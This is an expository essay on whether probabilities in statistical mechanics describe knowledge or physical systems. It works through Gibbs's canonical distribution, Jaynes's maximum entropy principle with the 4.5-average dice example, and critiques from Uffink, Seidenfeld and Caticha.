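# Subjective and physical probability in statistical mechanics: what maximum-entropy distributions describe

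## Microstates, ensembles and two meanings of probability

Statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of ordinary matter, such as the pressure of a gas or the melting of ice, by the motions of its particles. James Clerk Maxwell, Ludwig Boltzmann and Josiah Willard Gibbs developed most of it between about 1860 and 1902. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, and nobody can measure the position and velocity of each one. Physicists therefore assign probabilities to the possible arrangements of the molecules and use those probabilities to calculate averages.

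It is unclear whether the probabilities in statistical mechanics describe someone's knowledge of a gas or the gas itself. They enter the theory because nobody knows the exact microstate, which suggests that they describe knowledge. But they yield predictions about pressures and heat capacities that any laboratory can measure, and a failed prediction would count against the theory, which suggests that they describe the gas. The philosopher of physics Wayne Myrvold (2012) describes the puzzle in much this way in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics* and thinks that neither reading works by itself. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that the probabilities express information. His opponents reply that coffee cools regardless of what anyone knows about it.

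### Describing a gas

A microstate is a full specification of a system. For a gas of n molecules, it consists of 6n numbers, three for each molecule's position and three for its momentum. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 6n-dimensional space called the system's phase space. A macrostate is a coarser description that gives only a few measurable quantities, such as energy, volume and pressure. The microstate determines the macrostate, but very many microstates share each macrostate. For example, swapping the positions and momenta of two molecules of the same kind changes the microstate but not the pressure.

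Classical mechanics is deterministic, meaning that every microstate has exactly one future and one past. A region of phase space, such as all the microstates compatible with given temperature and pressure readings, therefore evolves in a definite way as its points move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) describes the region as a blob that can change its shape but not its volume. This is Liouville's theorem, m(TₜA) = m(A), where A is the initial region, TₜA is the region its points occupy after a time t, and m measures volume. The volume must be measured in positions and momenta. Using velocities instead of momenta changes the relative weights of heavy and light molecules.

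Under these laws, a probability distribution over microstates moves through phase space like an incompressible fluid. Because each microstate also keeps its energy as it moves, a distribution whose density depends only on energy never changes. Such distributions are the natural candidates for describing equilibrium, the condition in which a system's measurable properties have stopped changing.

Gibbs gave these distributions a concrete form. He asked his readers to imagine a great number of independent systems, alike in their macroscopic properties but in different microstates, and took the probability of a region of phase space to be the fraction of those systems whose microstates lie in it. He called the imaginary collection an ensemble. For an isolated system of known energy, the ensemble spreads evenly over the microstates with that energy. For a system that exchanges energy with large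 surroundings at temperature T (a "heat bath"), Gibbs used the canonical distribution:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/kT) / Z

Here E(x) is the energy of microstate x, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), and Z is the sum of all the exponential weights, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Gibbs chose this form because when two systems with canonical distributions come into weak contact, their joint distribution stays approximately constant only if their temperatures are equal. Real bodies likewise stop exchanging heat when their temperatures are equal. Myrvold (2014), in a survey also called *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, points out that Gibbs was careful not to call this a proof, because other distributions share the property. Jaynes later derived the same formula from a premise about information.

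The simplest example is a particle with two microstates, one of energy 0 and one of energy ε, where ε is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or kT at 300 kelvin (roughly room temperature). At that temperature the lower state has weight 1 and the upper state has weight exp(−1) = 0.37, so the probability of the upper state is 0.37/1.37, or 27 per cent. At 100 kelvin the exponent is −3, the upper state's weight falls to 0.05, and its probability falls to 4.7 per cent. The average energy falls from 0.27ε to 0.047ε. The probability of the upper state never exceeds one half, however hot the bath is.

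The Gibbs entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads over the microstates. It is −k times the sum of p log p over the microstates, where p is the probability of each microstate. For the two-level particle it is 0.58k at 300 kelvin and 0.19k at 100 kelvin. It would be zero if one microstate had all the probability, and its maximum is k log 2, or 0.69k, when the two microstates are equally probable.

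Boltzmann's entropy is a different quantity, S = k log W, where W is the number of microstates that belong to a macrostate or, for a classical gas, the volume they fill in phase space. The formula is on Boltzmann's tombstone, although he never wrote it down himself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics* (2004) notes. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, illustrates the counting with a box of 100 coins. Exactly one arrangement has every coin showing heads, while about 10²⁹ arrangements have fifty heads and fifty tails. If the coins start as all heads, shaking the box will bring them close to an even split. With 10²³ molecules in place of 100 coins, the disproportion is far greater.

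The Boltzmann entropy depends on which macrostate the actual gas is in, while the Gibbs entropy depends on a probability distribution. For a large body in equilibrium the two are nearly equal, up to a constant, because the spread of energy in the canonical distribution, relative to the average, shrinks as one over the square root of the number of particles. For 10²³ particles, this relative spread is about three parts in a trillion. Out of equilibrium the two entropies differ. When an isolated gas spreads through a box, its Boltzmann entropy rises, but its Gibbs entropy stays exactly constant, by Liouville's theorem.

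### Credence, chance and frequency

A physicist who says that the particle at 300 kelvin has a 27 per cent probability of being in its upper state may mean one of three things. She may mean that a sensible person would be 27 per cent confident of finding it there, which is a credence, or degree of belief. She may mean that the particle and its bath form a physical arrangement with that tendency, regardless of what anyone knows about it, which is a chance. Or she may mean that about 27 in every 100 such particles are in the upper state, which is a relative frequency. The arithmetic is the same in all three cases, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

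Myrvold's 2012 paper gives an example of the error that can come from confusing credence with chance. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might give equal credence to heads and tails, but this does not justify confidence that about half of a long run of tosses will be heads. That prediction treats "my credence in heads is one half" as if it were "I am certain that the chance of heads is one half". Suppose one person is sure the coin is fair, and another thinks every value for the chance of heads, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. Both give heads a probability of one half on a single toss. For two tosses, the first person gives 1/4 to each of the outcomes HH, HT, TH and TT, while the second gives them 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, because a head on the first toss makes it more likely that the coin favours heads. For a hundred tosses, the first person is about 96 per cent confident of between 40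 and 60 heads, and the second only about 21 per cent confident, because the second person considers every number of heads from 0 to 100 equally probable.

A credence does not define a chance, and a chance can exist without any matching credence, as when dice are loaded and nobody suspects it.

Many physicists define chance as a frequency, but this definition is circular. The chance of drawing a black ball from an urn equals the proportion of black balls only if each ball has an equal chance of being drawn, and that condition already uses the idea of chance. A long series of tosses raises the same difficulty. By the strong law of large numbers, the frequency of heads in an infinite run of independent tosses converges to the chance of heads, except for a set of runs that has probability zero. That probability cannot itself be a limiting frequency without circularity. A frequency also depends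 on which series one counts. Chakraborty asks for the probability that a cow will die at the age of 15, and the answer varies with the class of cows one puts her in.

Frequency, chance and credence are still connected. If a coin has chance λ of landing heads, the probability of a particular sequence of N tosses with m heads is λᵐ(1−λ)ᴺ⁻ᵐ. This probability peaks at λ = m/N, and the peak becomes sharper as N grows. The observed frequency is therefore evidence about the chance, and this evidence changes one's credences. The step relies on what David Lewis named the Principal Principle. Roughly, on the supposition that the chance of an event is λ, one's credence in the event should also be λ.

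People on both sides of the argument about statistical mechanics tend to conflate two other questions. "Subjective or objective" concerns whether a probability is one person's opinion or something about which a person can be right or wrong. "Epistemic or ontic" (here, "ontic" means "physical") concerns whether the probability is about our ignorance of a matter already settled or about something in the world that no further information would settle. Bacciagaluppi (2020), in *Unscrambling Subjective and Epistemic Probabilities*, argues that either answer to one question can go with either answer to the other. One of his examples is Beethoven's birthday. The records show a baptism on 17 December 1770 but no date of birth, so Beethoven was probably born on the 16th. That "probably" is entirely about our ignorance, because the date is already settled, yet it is hardly a matter of taste, since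 anyone who knows the records ought to say much the same. Conversely, someone who holds that all probabilities are personal opinions can still have an opinion about when a radium atom will decay, which is a physical event that nothing has yet settled.

Jaynes treats probability as epistemic, but not as a matter of personal opinion. As an objective Bayesian, he held that two reasonable people with the same information must assign the same probabilities, whereas personalists let them differ. The objection that physics can't depend on anyone's whims therefore doesn't apply to his view. Bacciagaluppi raises an objection that may apply: if a reasoner ignores easily available information about the physical situation, the maximum-entropy rule will still produce probabilities, but they will have little to do with that situation.

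### How the second law became a matter of probability

Nineteenth-century physicists wanted to keep probability out of the foundations of their subject. Rudolf Clausius's version of the second law of thermodynamics states, without exceptions, that heat cannot pass from a colder body to a warmer one unless some other change also occurs. In his first paper on the law, in 1866, Boltzmann claimed to derive it from mechanics without mentioning probability.

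The laws of motion work equally well backwards. If a gas has spread from one corner through a whole box and every molecule's velocity is then reversed, the gas will retrace its path into the corner, so mechanics alone cannot rule out that motion. Maxwell had seen this by 1867, when he first described, in a letter, what William Thomson later named Maxwell's demon. The demon watches single molecules and opens a small hole between two portions of gas so that only fast ones pass one way and only slow ones the other, which makes one side hotter without anybody doing work. Myrvold (2011), in *Statistical mechanics and thermodynamics*, quotes Maxwell's 1870 conclusion that the second law is as true as the statement that if you throw a tumbler of water into the sea, you cannot get the same water out again.

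Gibbs reached the same view in 1875 by considering mixed gases. He judged it improbable, but no longer impossible, that they would separate by their own motions. Boltzmann took longer to reach it. In 1872 he argued that collisions between molecules must drive a gas to equilibrium, and presented the result as the mechanical counterpart of the second law. The argument assumed, though he did not single this out, that the velocities of two molecules about to collide are statistically independent. His friend and former teacher Josef Loschmidt raised the reversibility objection in 1876. The next year Boltzmann conceded that no purely mechanical proof was possible, and worked out the connection between entropy and phase-space volume.

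The old law was replaced by a statement of the kind that Frigg (2008), in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, calls Boltzmann's Law: if the entropy of a system is now far below its maximum, then it is highly probable that it will be no lower at any later time. Maxwell went further in 1878 and wrote that small groups of molecules violate the second law all the time. For a visible body, the probability of a measurable violation within any reasonable number of years is negligible.

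If the microstate at noon fixes everything that follows, the chance that the gas will be back in its corner at one o'clock is either zero or one, so that "highly probable" is hard to read as a chance. The same goes for roulette. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, recalls that in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon took a device into casinos that predicted the wheel better than the standard odds did, which makes those odds seem to reflect the other gamblers' limited information. According to *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025), the standard view is still that probabilities in classical physics are epistemic and that only quantum mechanics introduces physical ones. Myrvold suspects that such worries led later nineteenth-century writers to replace chances with frequencies. Gibbs did so openly,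 while Boltzmann moved between the fraction of molecules in a state, the fraction of time spent in it and the fraction of an ensemble. But frequencies cannot define chances, and purely epistemic probabilities are hard to reconcile with a theory meant to recover objective laws of heat.

Do the maximum-entropy distributions of statistical mechanics describe a physical system, what someone knows about it, or something defined by both? If such a distribution predicts well but is not the process that produced the data, does it explain anything?

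## Jaynes's maximum entropy principle

In two 1957 papers, both titled "Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics", the American physicist Edwin Thompson Jaynes argued that the probabilities in statistical mechanics describe what someone knows about a system. He argued that physicists can calculate these probabilities from a general rule of reasoning, the maximum entropy principle, which is to adopt the probability distribution with the largest entropy among all those that fit the known facts.

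### Statistical mechanics as inference

The idea came from communication theory. In 1948 Claude Shannon published a measure of how uncertain someone is about which of several messages will arrive. For messages with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Multiplied by Boltzmann's constant k, this is the Gibbs entropy. According to Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Jaynes came across Shannon's work in the Princeton University library as a graduate student. In 1956 he called it the most important work by any scientist since the Dirac equation, the relativistic quantum equation for the electron. Other physicists had a low opinion of Shannon's entropy because it had given them no new results. Shannon advised moderation in applying his theory to other fields.

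The physicist Léon Brillouin had already claimed in 1952 that the resemblance between the two entropies was no coincidence. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) describes Jaynes's contribution as seeing that Shannon's mathematics applies to any kind of information, not only to information sent down a channel.

Textbooks before Jaynes usually added a hypothesis to the laws of mechanics, such as that an isolated system, over a long time, spends time in each region of its available phase space in proportion to the region's volume, or that all microstates of the same energy are equally probable. Jaynes held that statistical mechanics needs neither. He divided it into a physical part, which consists only of correctly listing a system's possible states and their properties, and a statistical part, which is ordinary reasoning from incomplete information. In his view,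 the usual rules of calculation belong to the statistical part, so they would give the best estimates the available information allows even if experiments disagreed with them. Jaynes called the result "subjective statistical mechanics". His second paper extended the method to quantum systems and to the connection between irreversible processes and the loss of information.

### Deriving the canonical distribution

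Suppose a system has microstates with energies E₁, E₂ and so on, and a physicist knows only that its average energy is U. Her probabilities must satisfy two constraints:

Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢEᵢ = U

For a particle with only two microstates, of energies 0 and ε, these equations determine the probabilities. If the average energy is 0.27ε, the upper state must have probability 0.27. With a third microstate of energy 2ε, more than one distribution can satisfy the equations. If the average energy is 0.5ε, the three probabilities could be 0.5, 0.5 and 0, or 0.75, 0 and 0.25, or any weighted average of these two distributions. Jaynes's rule selects the distribution with the largest H.

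A standard technique for finding a maximum under constraints, due to Joseph-Louis Lagrange, attaches an unknown number, called a multiplier, to each constraint. Here the multipliers are α and β, and the expression to maximise is

H − α(Σ pᵢ − 1) − β(Σ pᵢEᵢ − U)

The probabilities can now vary as if they were free. At the maximum, a tiny change in any one of them makes no difference to the expression, so its derivative with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

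−log pᵢ − 1 − α − βEᵢ = 0

Solving for pᵢ gives exp(−1 − α) times exp(−βEᵢ). The first factor is the same for every microstate, and because the probabilities add up to one, it must equal one divided by the sum of the exponentials:

pᵢ = exp(−βEᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−βEᵢ)

This is the canonical distribution, with β where Gibbs had 1/kT. The energy constraint fixes β through the relation U = −d(log Z)/dβ. For the three-level particle with an average energy of 0.5ε, the probabilities are 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, each 0.434 times the one before.

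The canonical distribution p has a larger entropy than any other distribution with the same average energy, so the zero derivative marks a maximum. For any distribution q with that average energy, H(p) − H(q) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ). This sum is never negative, and it is zero only if q and p are the same.

So far β is only a number chosen to give the required average energy. It gets its physical meaning from a comparison with thermodynamics. The maximum value of H is log Z + βU, and if U rises slightly while the energy levels stay fixed, H rises by β times the increase. In thermodynamics, a small amount of heat Q raises the entropy of a body at temperature T by Q/T. If kH is the thermodynamic entropy, then kβ = 1/T, so β = 1/kT. For the three-level particle, with ε equal to 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules as before, the temperature is about 360 kelvin.

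We can check the identification of β with inverse temperature by considering two bodies that can exchange energy. If the physicist knows only their total average energy, the calculation has one energy constraint and hence one multiplier. Both bodies therefore get the same β, just as two bodies in contact come to the same temperature. The statistical argument alone gives the form of the distribution, but the claim that β is an inverse temperature also relies on facts about heat.

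*Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) gives the general solution for any number of known averages. If the averages of the quantities f₁, f₂ and so on are known, the probability of a state is proportional to exp(λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + …), with one multiplier λ for each constraint. Fixing the average number of particles as well as the average energy gives the grand canonical distribution, which physicists use for systems that exchange particles with their surroundings. If the only constraint is that the probabilities add up to one, every state gets the same probability.

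Gibbs had done nearly the same calculation in 1902. He looked for the distribution with the lowest average value of log p for a given average energy, which is the same as maximising the entropy. But he did not clearly explain why to minimise that quantity, so, Jaynes writes, physicists argued about the method for sixty years. Jaynes thought Shannon had supplied the missing reason.

### A die that averages 4.5

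In lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, Jaynes illustrated the principle with a problem about a die rather than heat. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* describes the problem. A die has been thrown many times, and we are told only that the average number of spots was 4.5, where a fair die would give about 3.5. The task is to assign a probability to each face on the next throw.

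The derivation is the same as above, with the number of spots in place of the energy. The probability of x spots is proportional to rˣ, and r must be about 1.449 for the average to be 4.5. Each face is therefore about 45 per cent more probable than the face with one spot fewer. The table compares the result with two other distributions that also average 4.5.

| Spots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
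| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Equal steps | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 |
| A possible loaded die | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.400 |

Jaynes claims that the numbers in the first row are the right probabilities for someone who knows only the average. He does not claim that the die will show a six in 34.7 per cent of future throws. A lead weight under the face with one spot could produce a die like the one in the last row, which never shows a one and shows a six 40 per cent of the time. Such a die is consistent with the reported average. Jaynes would expect someone who knew about the lead to use that information and get different probabilities.

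The method also indicates how uncertain its predictions are. In one of Jaynes's examples, an impurity atom can sit at any of a row of sites in a crystal, and X-ray experiments have shown that the cosine of an angle proportional to the atom's position averages 0.3. The maximum-entropy estimate of the square of the sine of that angle is then 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.35, so any value between 0.13 and 0.83 is reasonably likely. The prediction is vague because an average of 0.3 is a weak constraint. If the cosine had averaged 0.95, the estimate would be 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.12. In a gas, the enormous number of microstates keeps the relative spread of the energy tiny, which is why, in Jaynes's view, so little information about a gas yields such firm predictions.

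### Reasons for maximising entropy

Jaynes's first reason for choosing the distribution with the largest entropy, rather than the equal steps in the second row, was Shannon's theorem. Shannon required a measure of uncertainty to change smoothly with the probabilities, to grow with the number of outcomes when they are equally probable, and to be the same whether a choice happens all at once or in stages. For example, a choice among three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 can be split into two stages. The first stage decides between the first outcome and the other two, at even odds. The second, needed only half the time, decides between the remaining two, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The first stage has an uncertainty of 0.693 and the second 0.637, which counts half because the stage arises only half the time. The total is 1.011, the same as for the single three-way choice. Shannon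 proved that only −Σ p log p, up to a constant multiplier, meets all three conditions.

To justify maximizing entropy, Jaynes needs a premise beyond the claim that entropy measures uncertainty. The premise is that a distribution with less entropy than the known facts allow would assume something the reasoner does not know. Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, gives a similar rationale, that the maximum-entropy distribution is the least committal about whatever the evidence leaves open. The theorem will not persuade someone who doubts that a single number can measure how committal a distribution is.

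Shannon's theorem applies only to discrete outcomes. For a continuous quantity, the maximum-entropy distribution depends on which variables one uses, and Jaynes accepted that the principle then needs a supplement. In classical statistical mechanics, the supplement is the choice to measure volume in positions and momenta, which Liouville's theorem makes natural. That choice rests on the laws of motion, so even on Jaynes's account the distribution depends on more physics than the average energy.

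Jaynes credited Graham Wallis with an argument for maximizing entropy that does not rely on any measure of uncertainty. Suppose we divide the total probability into 1,000 equal grains and scatter them blindly among the six faces of the die, starting over whenever the resulting distribution does not average 4.5. The number of ways to get n₁ grains on the first face, n₂ on the second and so on is 1,000!/(n₁! n₂! … n₆!). Among the distributions that average 4.5, the one with the most ways is very close to the first row of the table. A division of 54, 79, 114, 166, 240 and 347 grains can be produced in about fifty million times as many ways as the equal-steps division of 24, 81, 138, 195, 252 and 310. As the number of grains grows, the logarithm of the number of ways, divided by the number of grains, approaches H. The distribution that blind scattering would produce most often, among those that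 average 4.5, is therefore the one with the largest entropy.

The same arithmetic connects the principle to frequencies if one counts sequences of throws instead of grains. About 95 per cent of the possible sequences of 1,000 throws that average 4.5 have frequencies whose entropy is within 0.005 of the maximum, 1.614. The equal-steps distribution has an entropy of 1.596, well outside that range.

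Both counts assume that every scattering, or every sequence, is equally probable at the start. A reader who rejects equal probabilities for unknown outcomes has no more reason to accept them for unknown sequences. A real die also need not match the count, and the loaded die in the last row of the table will keep producing sequences of a kind that is extremely rare in the count. *What is the question that MaxEnt answers?* similarly objects that Wallis's argument is an interesting theorem about the limit of a counting formula but does not explain why anyone should maximise entropy.

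In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson took a different approach, asking what any consistent rule for drawing conclusions from averages would have to be like, without first deciding what entropy measures. *The Census and the Second Law* (2017) summarises their guiding idea as the principle that equivalent ways of solving a problem should all lead to the same answer. The rule should give a single answer that does not depend on the coordinates used to describe the problem. The answer should also be the same whether one treats two independent systems separately or together, and whether one deals with separate groups of outcomes one by one or all at once. Shore and Johnson concluded that only maximising Shannon's entropy, or its generalisation for a non-uniform starting distribution, satisfies these requirements.

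The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink disputed this conclusion. As *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) explains, he showed that Shore and Johnson's original requirements allow a family of entropies, including Shannon's. Another member of the family leads to the rule of minimizing the sum of the squared probabilities. For the die, that rule gives exactly the equal steps in the second row of the table.

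The dispute is over the requirement about independent systems. Suppose we know only the average for each of two dice. Shannon's entropy then gives a joint distribution in which the dice are independent, so seeing one doesn't help in guessing the other, while the sum-of-squares rule gives one in which they are not independent. Shore and Johnson's proof assumes independence here, but the separate averages don't show whether the dice are connected. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023) argues that Shannon's entropy is the right choice only if the systems are independent, and that otherwise its maximum is not the least committal distribution. Largely because of Uffink's criticism, *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) prefers the Wallis derivation.

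Jaynes regarded the same feature as a merit. In *Prior Probabilities* he considered n trials, each a success or a failure, where the only information is that the expected number of successes is np. Maximising the entropy over all possible sequences gives each sequence with r successes the probability pʳ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. This is the formula for independent tosses of a coin with bias p, although the problem did not assume independence. Jaynes held that one should not assume connections between the trials without information about them. He doubted that any other entropy could reproduce such standard results. The main question the axioms leave open is whether a lack of information about a connection justifies a probability distribution without one. This matters for physics because the molecules of a liquid certainly influence one another.

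### Information and frequency

A physicist could use Jaynes's rule for calculating probabilities simply because it works, without accepting his interpretation of them. In *Clearing Up Mysteries* (1989), Jaynes says that a probability is something we assign to represent a state of knowledge, whereas a frequency is a property of the world that we can measure or estimate. A probability of 0.347 for a six expresses what follows from the reported average. It may be a good estimate of the proportion of sixes in the next thousand throws, but that proportion is a fact about the die and the way somebody throws it.

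Jaynes called the confusion of subjective and physical probability the "mind projection fallacy". The name alludes to a film projector, which makes marks on film look like real objects moving on a screen. In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), he distinguishes two versions of the error. One is to mistake something one has imagined for a real property of nature. The other is to conclude from one's own ignorance that nature is undecided. His examples include calling a series of measurements "random", as if randomness were a property like mass, and claiming that a quantum event has no cause because quantum theory does not supply one.

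Jaynes supported his view with an example about counting events, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter. Suppose the clicks come independently, at an average rate of two a minute. Knowing only this, one expects ten clicks in the first five minutes. If one then learns that there were 30 clicks in the first ten minutes, the best estimate for the first five becomes 15, and the average rate no longer matters. Clicks in the second five minutes cannot have caused clicks in the first five. The probability changed because the information did, so he concluded that logical dependence is different from physical influence.

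The example shows that a conditional probability need not describe a cause, but it does not show that the rate of two clicks a minute describes only a state of knowledge. Someone who thinks that radioactive atoms have a physical chance of decaying would do the same calculation and get 15. Ignorance alone does not justify concluding that nature is indeterministic, but most physicists who believe in quantum chances have other grounds, including the success of a theory that includes such chances.

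In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes calls probabilities "subjective" because they describe a state of knowledge and not something an experiment could measure. But he also requires them to be "objective", meaning that they don't depend on the personality of the person who uses them. He therefore requires the same information to lead to the same probabilities, and writes that personal probabilities of the kind the statistician Leonard Savage defended belong to psychology.

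The principle works only if the information is definite enough to determine an answer. Jaynes therefore limited it to what he called testable information, meaning information for which there is a procedure to settle whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. "The average number of spots is 4.5" is testable, but "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the quantity might be greater than 100" is not, even if Jones is usually right.

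People with different information about the same system will get different distributions, and on Jaynes's view none of them has made a mistake. He imagines a Mr A who knows the averages of two quantities and a Mr B who also knows the average of a third. Mr B's distribution has an entropy no larger than Mr A's, because he maximises it under an extra constraint. The two entropies are equal only if the third average is what Mr A would have predicted. The entropy of a gas therefore depends on the description one chooses, which Jaynes later tied to the quantities an experimenter can control. Critics have questioned whether an average measured in the past gives the kind of knowledge that the constraint expresses.

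### What a failed prediction reveals

If the measured third average differs from Mr A's prediction, the observed frequencies cannot fully match his distribution. Mr B may be wrong too, because constraints he doesn't know about may be at work. Jaynes claims only that if the calculation includes every constraint operating in the experiment, the maximum-entropy distribution is overwhelmingly the most likely frequency distribution to be observed. Persistent disagreement therefore means that a constraint is missing, and the pattern of the disagreement gives a clue to what it is. Agreement doesn't show that every constraint has been included, because some constraints may leave the frequencies unchanged but affect something else, such as correlations between successive results.

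If a die showed no ones and 40 per cent sixes over a long run, Jaynes would look for a cause such as a lead weight. He would keep the maximum-entropy rule and revise the information used with it. In *Clearing Up Mysteries*, he compares a person who rejects the method because of a wrong prediction to someone who disconnects a fire alarm because the bell is annoying. He thought probability theory was most valuable when its predictions were wrong, since we learn nothing new about the world from a correct one.

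Jaynes's main historical example is the origin of quantum theory. By 1900, physicists knew that Gibbs's canonical distribution, applied to classical mechanics, gave wrong values for heat capacities and other measurable properties. He writes that real systems always had lower entropy than predicted, which suggested that the laws of physics contained a constraint missing from classical mechanics. The constraint turned out to be that a system can have only certain energies. Max Planck found it for radiation, Albert Einstein and Peter Debye for solids, and Niels Bohr for single atoms. By 1927, physicists had a theory for calculating the allowed energies.

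The example suits Jaynes's division of statistical mechanics into two parts. Physicists corrected the list of possible states and kept the rule for assigning probabilities to them, so the canonical distribution carried over into quantum mechanics. But if every wrong prediction counts against the information and never against the rule, no experiment could show that the rule is wrong. Jaynes accepted this, and said that the theory of coin tossing is in the same position. When the frequency of heads disagrees with the calculation, we conclude that the coin is biased or the tosses are not independent, and we keep the rules of probability. The comparison holds for the arithmetic of probability, which both sides accept. It is less clear that it holds for the choice of Shannon's entropy, because the failures of a rule that minimised the sum of squares could also be blamed on missing constraints.

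## Whether the principle captures a state of knowledge

For Jaynes, the probability of 0.347 for a six expresses only what follows from an average of 4.5 spots. This is right only if the reasoner already has the correct list of possible outcomes, what she has learned is a constraint on probabilities, and maximising the entropy adds no further information. Critics have attacked all three assumptions, mostly with dice, because the rival answers are easy to work out for a die.

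### Redescribing the possibilities

Suppose we know only that a square's side is between 0 and 2 metres long. Someone who is indifferent among the possible lengths gives probability 1/2 to a side shorter than 1 metre. Someone who is indifferent among the possible areas, which range from 0 to 4 square metres, gives probability 1/4 to an area below 1 square metre. Yet the side is shorter than 1 metre exactly when the area is below 1 square metre. Maximising the entropy does not settle which answer is right, because with only the range to go on, it spreads probability evenly over whichever variable one chose at the start.

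Physicists face the same choice, since kinetic energy is proportional to the square of momentum. If a particle's momentum lies between zero and some maximum, an even spread over momentum gives the lower half of that range probability 1/2, while an even spread over kinetic energy gives it 1/4.

Jaynes's answer, in *Prior Probabilities*, was to measure entropy relative to a weighting m(x) of the possibilities, as −∫ p(x) log[p(x)/m(x)] dx, whose value does not depend on the choice of variable. To find m, he asked which changes to a problem would leave a person's information the same. These changes form a symmetry group, and m must be an invariant measure, meaning that it stays the same under all of them. If nothing in the problem favours one unit of length, someone who works in metres and someone who works in feet have the same information, and only a weighting proportional to 1/x treats them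 alike. With this weighting, a square with a side between 0.5 and 2 metres has probability 1/2 of having a side shorter than 1 metre, and the same probability of having an area below 1 square metre. Uniform distributions over side and over area would give 1/3 and 1/5 respectively. The weighting does not work for the original square, because 1/x puts infinite weight near zero. The reasoner must also know which changes leave her information the same, and she cannot learn that from ignorance alone.

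For a gas, Jaynes could take the weighting from mechanics, because by Liouville's theorem the motion preserves volume in positions and momenta. This does not quite fix the choice, since the motion also leaves unchanged any weighting that depends only on the total energy. The physicist Steven van Enk (2014), in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*, traces the right weighting to quantum mechanics, where a particle's possible states can be counted and each takes up a volume of h³ in positions and momenta (h is Planck's constant). Jaynes could accept this, because he had assigned the listing of states to the physical part of statistical mechanics. But then the canonical distribution expresses knowledge of quantum mechanics as well as of an average energy.

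A die has no such law behind its list of outcomes. As van Enk recalls, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out in 1986 that an observer can also record the one or two side faces she sees after each throw, and that maximising the entropy over this more detailed list gives a different answer. In a simpler case, an observer notes, whenever a six comes up, whether its two rows of three spots point towards her or run across. She now has seven outcomes, two of which are sixes. If the average is 4.5, the maximum-entropy probability of a six rises from 0.347 to 0.420 and that of a one from 0.054 to 0.073, although she has learned nothing new about the die.

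A defender of the principle can restore the original answer by giving each kind of six half the weight of an ordinary face. That seems right, but only because we know that a die is a cube with six similar faces, which we can't learn from the reported average.

The list of outcomes matters so much because maximising the entropy under a constraint is the same as finding the distribution closest to uniform among those that satisfy the constraint. Harremoës (2025) notes in *Information Theory for expectation measures* that a theorem about large samples can justify looking for the closest distribution. Jaynes's principle may then be needed only to justify starting from the uniform distribution.

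### From an average to a constraint

Jaynes's rule needs an expectation value, which is a property of a probability distribution, but an experimenter has the average of some actual results. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, argues that equating the two is a separate rule, and that Jaynes's argument for it is unsatisfactory. Other ways of turning the same data into a constraint lead to very different probabilities.

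The rule that sets the expectation equal to the observed average cannot hold in general. If someone throws a die once and gets a six, the average is 6. The only distribution with an expectation of 6 gives a six probability 1, so the rule would make her certain of another six. Jaynes avoided this by specifying a very large number of throws, for which the law of large numbers makes the average very probably close to the expectation. But that law concerns repeated trials with fixed probabilities, so relying on it here already treats the die as though it had stable chances, which are not obviously a matter of information.

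The physicist Ariel Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, defends the maximum-entropy method but rejects the constraint rule as Jaynes used it. He first maximises the entropy with the expectation left unknown, which gives a family of canonical distributions with an unknown multiplier λ, and then estimates λ from the data with Bayes's theorem. For n independent results, the most probable λ satisfies

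expectation = sample average − (1/n) × d log p(λ)/dλ

where p(λ) is the prior, the reasoner's distribution for λ before she saw the data. Jaynes had left out the last term. Suppose someone has a bell-shaped prior that makes her about two-thirds sure that a die's expectation lies within 0.3 of 3.5. If 20 throws average 4.5, her best estimate of the expectation is only about 3.87. If 2,000 throws average 4.5, it is 4.48.

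The result also depends on which averages are imposed. Someone with a full record of the throws also knows the averages of the squares and cubes of the results. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), a page in the statistician Cosma Shalizi's online notebooks, points out that if she imposes everything she knows, she gets back the observed frequencies, and that if she imposes less, she has assumed that the rest doesn't matter. Shalizi also warns that an expectation can be a poor guide to what happens. In some models of random networks, two kinds of network are likely, and the expectation falls between them, where every outcome is very improbable. He thinks physicists are better placed than statisticians in one respect, because they have only a few large-scale measurements and so have no full record to discard.

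But a physicist seldom knows an expected energy either. Caticha grants this objection and replies that the energy constraint gives the right family of distributions whether or not anyone knows the value, and that the temperature can then be measured with a thermometer. This defends the formula well but Jaynes's reason for it less well, because the constraint is now justified by energy being the relevant quantity in thermal equilibrium, which someone has to establish by other means.

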